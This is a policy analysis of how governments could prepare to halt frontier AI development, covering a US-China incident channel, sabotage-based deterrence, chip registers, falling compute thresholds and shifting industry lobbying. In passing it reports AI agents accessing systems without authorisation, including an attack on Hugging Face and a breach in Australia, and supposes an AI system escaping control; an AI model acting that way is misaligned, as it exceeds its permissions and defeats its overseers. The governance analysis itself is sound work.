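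Talks resumed after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments in 2026. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in New York and left chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving them out may have helped to avoid a repeat of 2024. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, also led a first AI dialogue as part of trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

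On 25 and 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

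When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. But no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

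UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the US-China AI dialogue was set for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The incident channel depends on a light national measure. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials would have had nothing to send through the channel for most of that time.

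The threshold for an alert matters just as much. Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger one, which would cover a breach like the one in Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would exclude such a breach.

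Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these modest results may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be useful, but the two governments would still have no agreement on counting chips or admitting inspectors. On the day of a halt, the channel could at least help one government explain that an AI system had escaped before the other mistook the system's behaviour for a deliberate attack.

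### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also hold each other back without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate every other country. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project by covertly spoiling training runs or, if that fails, attacking data centres. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try to build superintelligence.

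They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, but that governments must work to keep it stable. They recommend agreeing on clear steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and giving rivals some view into those data centres.

That last recommendation shows why MAIM needs visibility as much as a treaty does. A government can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and if it overestimates a rival's progress, it may attack needlessly. Barnett and Scher think such an arrangement would remain stable only while governments can see each other's projects clearly and disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they may not if better algorithms reduce that number.

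According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM also requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage the project. Very good protection for model weights would help a halt, but it could make governments less certain that they could stop a rival.

The nuclear analogy is weakest on timing. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI systems improve gradually and governments may disagree about when a system has become intolerable. A developer can also resume a sabotaged training run from saved weights, so its rivals might have to attack repeatedly, risking war each time. Sabotage looks more useful as a threat against a country that breaks an agreement than as a substitute for an agreement, since inspectors working under the agreement could supply better evidence of what the country had done.

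### Does visibility tell rivals whom to race or attack?

Information about a rival can encourage a race as well as slow one. In the late 1950s, many American politicians feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. This removed the main argument for a crash programme, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American officials also publicly announced their advantage, which may have contributed to the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

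Better information about AI could have similarly mixed effects. If American officials learned that China was further behind than they had feared, they could slow down at less risk, but Chinese officials might respond to the gap by speeding up. Much depends on what leaders want. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", and an official who agrees with him will probably treat any close rival as a reason to race. Better information is more likely to slow a race if it comes with an offer to stop together.

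The fear of attack also has some basis. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that international inspectors had been visiting, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The inspectors' reports had shown how much uranium Iran had enriched and to what level, which strengthened the case of those who wanted to attack. But Iran's declarations had not revealed the locations of its main enrichment plants. An exiled opposition group had exposed the one at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies knew about the one at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009.

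A foreign air force could learn little from a register of large data centres that it couldn't learn from satellite images. An attacker would gain more from knowing which building held the most advanced model, where the developer kept copies of the weights and how it protected them. Similarly, under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged the coordinates of missile silos, which satellites could already see, but neither had to reveal where its submarines were at sea.

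An AI agreement could require governments to declare where chips are located and how many there are, and leave sensitive details for inspectors to check in person. Separating out sensitive details also makes sense at home, because foreign spies would want any government database of planned training runs and security arrangements. If officials kept that information apart from the chip register, they could later share the register without exposing the rest.

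## Which preparations must start early, and how long do they last?

A government could put some parts of an off switch in place in the week it ordered a halt, but it would have to start on others years earlier. Barnett and Scher ask which parts need an early start but don't answer the question, though recent bills and orders provide a rough answer.

### How much notice does each part need?

Officials can issue an order under an existing law almost at once. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter in June. A reporting rule takes months because officials must write it and set up an office to receive the reports. The other estimates in the table come from timetables in current bills and, for chips, from a rough calculation.

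| Part of the off switch | Time from decision to use | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| An order to one company under existing law | Hours to days | Very little, though a court may later overturn the order |
| Incident reports | About six months after a law passes | Writing the rule and staffing an office |
| A register of new chips and large data centres | About a year after a law passes | Writing the rule and collecting declarations |
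| Outside auditors with a right of entry | 18 months or more after a law passes | Licensing, vetting and training |
| Security features inside new chips | Four years or more | Design, manufacture and replacement of older chips |
| Mutual inspection with China | Probably years | Agreement on access to sensitive sites |

Chip features need the longest lead time of the preparations a government can arrange without a foreign partner. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that engineers must first develop thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for features such as tamper-proofing, and chipmakers must then adopt them.

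The new chips must then outnumber the old ones. If the world's computing power keeps growing tenfold every two years, chips sold in the first two years after a feature arrives will supply 90% of the total by the end of that period. If it only doubles each year, they will supply 75%. If design and testing take two years, a project that began in January 2027 would reach 90% of computing power in early 2031 at the faster rate. A government couldn't speed this up during a halt, and stopping deliveries of new chips would also stop the replacement of old ones.

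That may be too late. The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow AI development sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. A halt in those years would have to rely on people, paperwork and software that works on existing chips.

The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to try out its proposals now. It would start with a rule that companies use 5% to 20% of their compute for published safety research, because nobody has yet worked out exactly what they would have to publish.

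### When is it worth preparing for a halt that may never come?

Preparing for a halt is like buying insurance, because the cost comes now and the benefit comes only if something happens later. A measure is worth taking if

p × G × s > C + R

where

- p is the chance that the government will want a halt
- G is the gain from having prepared, if it does
- s is the share of that gain that is available when the halt comes
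- C is the cost of the measure
- R is the expected harm from its risks, such as leaks or abuse

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that there is a 10% chance the US government will want a halt within five years. With a register of chips and large data centres, officials could leave ordinary AI services running during the halt. Without one, they would have to switch most services off for two months while inspectors found and checked the chips. If those services are worth $300 billion a year, the register would save $50 billion in a halt.

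The share s depends on lead time and decay. Suppose the halt is equally likely in each of the five years. The register is useless in the first year, while officials build it, and fully useful in the second. After that it loses a fifth of its original value each year, as smaller clusters that it doesn't cover become dangerous. Its value over the five years is 0%, 100%, 80%, 60% and 40%, which averages 56%.

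The expected benefit is therefore 10% of $50 billion, times 56%, or $2.8 billion. If the register costs $100 million a year and its risks amount to another $500 million, the total cost is $1 billion, which is less than the expected benefit. This would remain true as long as the chance of a halt was above about 4%. Starting a year later would reduce the average share to 48% and the expected benefit to $2.4 billion. A chip feature that offered the same gain but became usable only in the fifth year would have a share of 20% and an expected benefit of $1 billion, though it would remain useful after the fifth year.

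This example counts only the disruption that the register prevents. Barnett and Scher fear human extinction. If G includes even a small reduction in that danger, R must include equally extreme harms, such as a war or a lasting dictatorship that the preparation makes slightly more likely, or almost any preparation will seem worthwhile. The formula is most useful for measures with modest risks, such as incident reports. Someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake would also count the risk that officials who have the means to order one will be more tempted to do so.

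Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a reason to use a higher value for p. Governments would need much the same monitoring to slow AI development, or to require certain safety techniques, as they would to stop it, so p should be the chance that a government will want to do any of the three. Barnett acknowledges that detailed monitoring of training is less useful to a government that relies on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports.

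### How fast does a compute threshold go out of date?

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so any limit on training compute gradually stops less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assume that

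capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compare models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. The average is 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

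The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on k, and only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data to measure k. Taken separately, those families give rates of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range is 1 to 50.

Other estimates differ just as much. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year, but with the amount of data and model size held fixed. An influential 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 found about 3 times a year for pretraining. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

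The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how one averages the results. Its forecast for the following year is 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. These are the right models to track for a halt, since a government must worry about whoever can reach a dangerous capability with the fewest chips. But one unusual release can easily distort a trend line drawn through a handful of record-setting models.

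The table shows how each rate would lower the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column gives the time until a developer could reach that capability within the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed in two years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 9.8 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
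| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 |

The capability that worries a government may be well beyond what today's models can do. If reaching it would take 10²⁸ FLOP with present methods, every figure in the last column doubles.

Officials can respond by lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The FRONTIER Act would not let officials do this on their own. A lower threshold also means monitoring more people. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, a training run that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 2,800 in two years. Those chips would use about 4 megawatts instead of 140, so inspectors could no longer rely on the electricity supply to notice the site.

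A halt might slow this decay. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Even with estimates from other research added, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. They attribute most of the rest to a few changes that save more compute as training runs grow, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to the transformers that language models now use. If they are right, limiting the size of training runs would also limit efficiency gains.

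This is encouraging but far from settled. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. It also notes that models improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data played a large part. Some of that data comes from other models. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. This method would remain available during a halt that left existing models on sale, though a model trained this way rarely surpasses the original.

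Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a limit on training compute doesn't count this extra computing.

### Scattered training, open weights and untracked chips

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates 5 of them almost impossible to reverse, 6 difficult and 4 reversible. Those rated almost impossible to reverse include better algorithms and the training and release of dangerous models. The reversible ones are mostly political, such as a government's refusal to accept inspections. These ratings are Barnett's own judgements, but they suggest that governments should work first on preventing what is hardest to undo, such as a leaked model, and later on what they can more easily correct, such as a bad policy.

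Training spread over many sites is in the middle group. Newer methods let each site train independently and share its results only occasionally. A site with 16 H100s, which MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such sites would need about a week if they lost no speed by working together, and under three months if they lost 90% of their speed. Their chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices.

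Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters so that a large model wouldn't fit, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites. A skilled opponent might disguise the transfers. The other remedy is to lower the 16-chip limit, which would come closer to requiring inspections of private homes.

Openly released weights remove the need for a large training run. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a user can run it on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Users can also add new skills to such a model by fine-tuning it, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, 1% of the total training compute would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s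 could do in a month.

No later measure can undo a model's release, so the useful preparations are those that work beforehand, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and good security for weights. Even an unreleased model is a lasting problem, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants a halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, including one whose only danger is that it could help build a more dangerous successor.

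The number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world's total, which falls as the total grows, because a developer needs only enough chips for one dangerous training run. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, 1,000 untracked chips could do two years from now what 36,000 do today. Preparations may also make the problem worse, since a government that expects a halt has a reason to stockpile chips before it starts. That risk is much greater with a publicly announced plan for a global ban than with a routine sales register.

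Barnett would discourage direct sales of chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would keep chips where inspectors could find them. But chip sellers would lose customers and small firms would depend on large ones, so this measure is more burdensome than a register.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until a developer has trained it. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This is a good argument for cheap measures but a weaker one for expensive measures, since the same uncertainty means that governments might still have another decade to act.

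### Would a halt store up a later jump in capability?

Critics argue that a halt could make AI more dangerous once the halt ends. If factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods during the halt, developers will be able to use them all at once when it ends. This buildup is often called an overhang.

If a halt on large training runs lasts two years, and in that time computing power grows tenfold and efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer could then start a training run equivalent to one 360 times larger than any before the halt. Developers might have gone even further without the halt, since training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But they would have trained several models along the way, and testers could have learned from each one before the next appeared.

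The AI Futures Project supports slowing AI development but shares this worry about unused compute. Even under its own simplest pause, companies could prepare training data for later use, and their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

Governments could reduce an overhang by limiting chip production and research on better algorithms during the halt, but both limits would make the halt far more intrusive. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some limits on research anyway. Limits on research are also hard to enforce, though Barnett hopes that so few people can advance the frontier that inspectors would notice if they disappeared into a secret project.

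Governments could also end the halt in steps, raising the compute ceiling threefold every few months and testing the new models each time. Developers would then pass through the intermediate stages that a sudden restart would skip. In the example, a 360-fold jump would become five or six smaller ones. Officials would need to keep their inspectors, records and legal powers until the last step, so a law that authorises a halt should also specify how it ends.

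A gradual restart does not help if one country breaks the agreement and the halt collapses. The AI Futures Project proposes that countries threaten to destroy one another's chips in that case, but this threat would itself be dangerous. The objection is therefore strongest against a long international halt, during which chips and research would pile up. Much less would build up during a domestic halt of a few months, and the preparations alone would cause no buildup. A chip register would even help, because officials could see how much computing power was unused before they decided how fast to restart.

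## How do companies resist these measures, and when do they accept them?

Most light-touch measures cost companies little, but some companies have spent heavily to stop them. Companies also disagree about which measures to oppose, because each one mainly affects a different part of the industry.

| Group | Measure that costs it most | What it would lose | Measure it can easily accept |
|---|---|---|---|
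| Chipmakers | Export bans | Sales to China | Incident reports |
| Frontier developers | Power to block a release or stop training | Income from new models, and their lead over rivals | Export controls, which mainly burden foreign competitors |
| Cloud providers | Customer checks and limits on remote access | Chinese customers, and some privacy for the rest | Reports on training runs, which their customers would file |
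| Open-weight developers | Limits on publishing weights | Their way of distributing models | Location checks on chips |
| Investors | Anything that lowers expected growth | Part of the value of their shares | One national rule in place of many state rules |

Export restrictions can cost chipmakers billions of dollars. After the United States restricted exports of the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. Microsoft, which buys Nvidia's chips for its cloud business, sided against Nvidia that year by supporting the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China.

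Open-weight developers are in the hardest position because nobody can switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. A duty to keep control of every copy of a model would amount to a ban on open release, but a duty to report incidents would burden them no more than other developers.

### Election money and the fight over state laws

Companies spend little on ordinary lobbying. In federal disclosures for 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Election spending in 2026 was far higher.

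Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that wants light federal regulation, began work in August 2025. Its main backers are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR News, 2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million in its first half-year. It also has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors. The network's rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and also has AI money behind it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

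Public First, which favors stricter rules, outspent Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, puts Public First's spending at over $63 million and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. The two networks spent $21.3 million on a single Democratic congressional primary in New York, in which Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost in June.

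Defeating Bores did not stop his law, and it mobilised the other side. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year and planned to give the same amount again, but withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash and had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that sending money through these corporations broke disclosure rules.

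Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. The difference is weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Those committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side, though much of this money came from crypto.

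Even a winning candidate may not support the policies a donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Such spending may influence lawmakers more through fear than through gratitude. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, argues in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that the network meant to scare lawmakers away from AI regulation altogether.

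The two sides disagree most about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A company that must satisfy fifty states has a fair reason to prefer one rule. But if Congress replaced state laws with little, it could end the incident reports that California now receives. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried to discourage state laws by executive order.

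More recent proposals tie preemption to federal duties. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November outline would instead set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws survive. For people who want the option of a halt, a minimum is better unless the federal duties are already strong, because it lets states correct weaknesses such as the FRONTIER Act's missing definition of loss of control.

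### Nvidia's retreat on chip tracking

Nvidia fought export controls in public for most of 2025. It attacked the AI Diffusion Rule in January, and in May Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. It opposed the GAIN AI Act, which congressional leaders left out of that year's defence bill. In December, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues.

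Nvidia also consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese customers about the licence terms that the US government had proposed for the H200. *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (Seattle Chinese Times, 2026) describes the congressional disclosures from which Reuters learned this. Companies often ask customers whether a rule is workable, but these terms were meant to restrain them. Nobody has shown that the customers' advice changed the terms.

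Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia's lawyers caused the transfer, since a suspected crime might have gone to prosecutors anyway.

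According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's political position began to collapse on 29 October 2026, when the New York Times revealed American suspicions about Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese asset. Jensen Huang told lawmakers that he hadn't believed this. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. The board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed it to.

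On 30 November, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia extended its location checks to foreign neoclouds and promised site visits after delivery. It also said it would appoint a chief compliance officer and support a law giving BIS clear authority over remote access, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. IANS reports that Nvidia said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many. Nvidia had fought Congress over much the same question a year earlier.

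Huang's language changed as well. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his opening statement he said that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. Brian Mast, who had questioned him and Nvidia's general counsel in private that week, said the company probably had controls suited to a maker of video-game chips (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*). The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both accused Nvidia in their opening statements of putting profit before security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

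Political pressure explains Nvidia's change of position much better than a technical breakthrough does, since Nvidia had already introduced its tracking software in 2025. Nvidia also had fewer sales to lose by accepting controls, because it had stopped shipping H200s to China and Chinese regulators were steering buyers towards domestic chips.

Huang still maintains that American companies should compete in China within security limits, and that a complete ban could speed up the development of Chinese processors. If the scandal fades and Chinese demand returns, Nvidia will have the same commercial reasons to resist as before, so Congress has good reason to put Nvidia's November offers into law while the company supports them.

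### From opposing SB 1047 to asking for national rules

OpenAI's position has changed more than once. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess catastrophic risks and be able to shut those models down. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged in federal law and that the bill could drive talent out of the state. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

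Axios (2025) observed in an interview with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that by March 2025 the leading developers had moved from asking for regulation to promising growth and victory over China. California then tried a lighter bill, SB 53, which kept disclosure and incident reports but dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed it, Newsom signed it in September 2025, and OpenAI now supports it along with the New York and Illinois laws.

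In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a national framework that would make CAISI testing compulsory for the most capable models. OpenAI said CAISI should not "approve or block deployments" and wanted federal law to displace state laws on the same risks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Developers would have to let CAISI test their models but could release them whatever the results.

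OpenAI went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, and Newsom signed two of them, on independent assessments and auditors, the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four, AFP reported in NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts government measures that help with "monitoring and coordination" to pace development.

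The day after the November election, OpenAI executive Lehane proposed an agenda for the 2028 presidential campaign that included ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, according to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed a bill with a shutdown requirement. The new proposal is much less specific than that bill, so the company could still object to the details of a future one.

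### Why did OpenAI change its position?

**Incidents.** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In a September statement, OpenAI asked that developers be required to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing, a duty that closely fits the attack. But OpenAI had already proposed compulsory testing in June, so the attack can explain only why it later asked for more.

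**Differing state laws** explain the June proposal well, since OpenAI wanted one federal framework in place of state rules on the same risks. Lehane calls the state route "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws create a standard that Congress later adopts. He also wrote that uniform rules should still be able to change, and he endorsed four state bills that add new duties. A company that cared only about uniformity would have had little reason to endorse them, but doing so risked little because the legislature had already passed all four.

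Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI supported state laws while its president, Brockman, helped fund a committee that wanted to displace them. Brockman gave his own money, so he and the company could take different positions, but together these put OpenAI's leaders in a good position whatever Congress decided.

**Advantage over smaller rivals.** Critics close to the White House say that the large developers want rules that would protect their dominance. The details of OpenAI's proposal mostly count against this. Lehane would apply the rules to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups, and he opposes using safety rules to restrict open models. A company trying to burden small competitors would want the rules to cover start-ups and restrict open models. Some duties could still deter a start-up from growing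 past the threshold, but BIS's proposed reporting rule would have taken a company about 330 hours a year, a small burden for a business that buys thousands of chips.

Competition with comparable companies is a more convincing motive for accepting limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's September pause in training as a reason for common standards. They proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing agreed levels of capability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that eight days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for such limits without saying where the first one should be set.

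The best evidence that the concern is real comes from actions that required some personal sacrifice. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in late July. According to the AI Futures Project, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, rather than to halt it immediately. Employees' objections also helped to stop Brockman's second donation, and OpenAI lost time to the September pause.

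The companies also had self-interested motives. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that has had a rogue-agent scandal has reason to look responsible before doing so. Public opinion was turning against AI, so OpenAI may have expected regulation and wanted to help write it.

Most likely, state laws made transparency rules acceptable to OpenAI, and incidents, better models and pressure from staff then made it willing to accept more. If so, some of its support may fade as people forget the summer of 2026. OpenAI's wish for competitors to be bound by the same rules should last longer. That wish is also the most useful motive for a halt, because a developer that fears losing ground by pausing alone could accept an order that stops everyone.

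### Trump's veto and the November election

Trump gave the developers no such order. He was suspicious of their September calls for a slower pace because industries do not normally ask for rules that could ruin them, but the calls could equally be sincere. A stronger reply to the companies is that the rules they have endorsed would not come close to ruining them.

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters had many reasons to vote against the president's party, and the podcast host Wiblin ranks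 AI only fourth or fifth in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who wants strong legislation, thinks a bill could get 60 votes but that a strict one would struggle to get enough votes to override a veto.

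Light measures have much better prospects than a halt. Wiblin expects bipartisan majorities for stronger export controls and for action against chip smuggling, and sees signs that whistleblower protection, incident reports and even kill switches could win enough support to override a veto. Congress can also attach such measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto, as it is doing by adding the chip bills to the defence budget. A halt would depend far more on the president's cooperation, because the executive branch would have to carry it out.

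A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than these measures, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. It has little chance of passing while Trump is president, but the prospect of a ban may make companies more willing to accept lighter requirements such as incident reporting.

The industry still has its main advantage after the election, which is that blocking a law is easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that nothing could pass the Senate without 60 votes. To block a bill, companies need to persuade only a minority of senators or the president. States have fewer such obstacles, and Democrats took full control of six more of them in November, so developers will probably face more state laws while Congress debates. That would give them more reason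 to accept a federal law.

### Does preparation lower resistance or raise it?

A company that already counts its chips and reports incidents has done most of the work needed to comply with the next such rule. It employs compliance staff, knows what officials ask for, and has learned whether its secrets leak. OpenAI accepted California's law and then similar laws in New York and Illinois, which fits this pattern, though the company may simply have expected all three to pass.

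Reports can also correct exaggerated fears on both sides. If a register shows that only a dozen companies run training clusters large enough for a halt to cover, thousands of smaller firms can see that it would not apply to them. Some businesses, including auditors, makers of verification devices and cloud companies that already meet the standards, will come to depend on the rules and would lobby to keep them, and perhaps to extend them.

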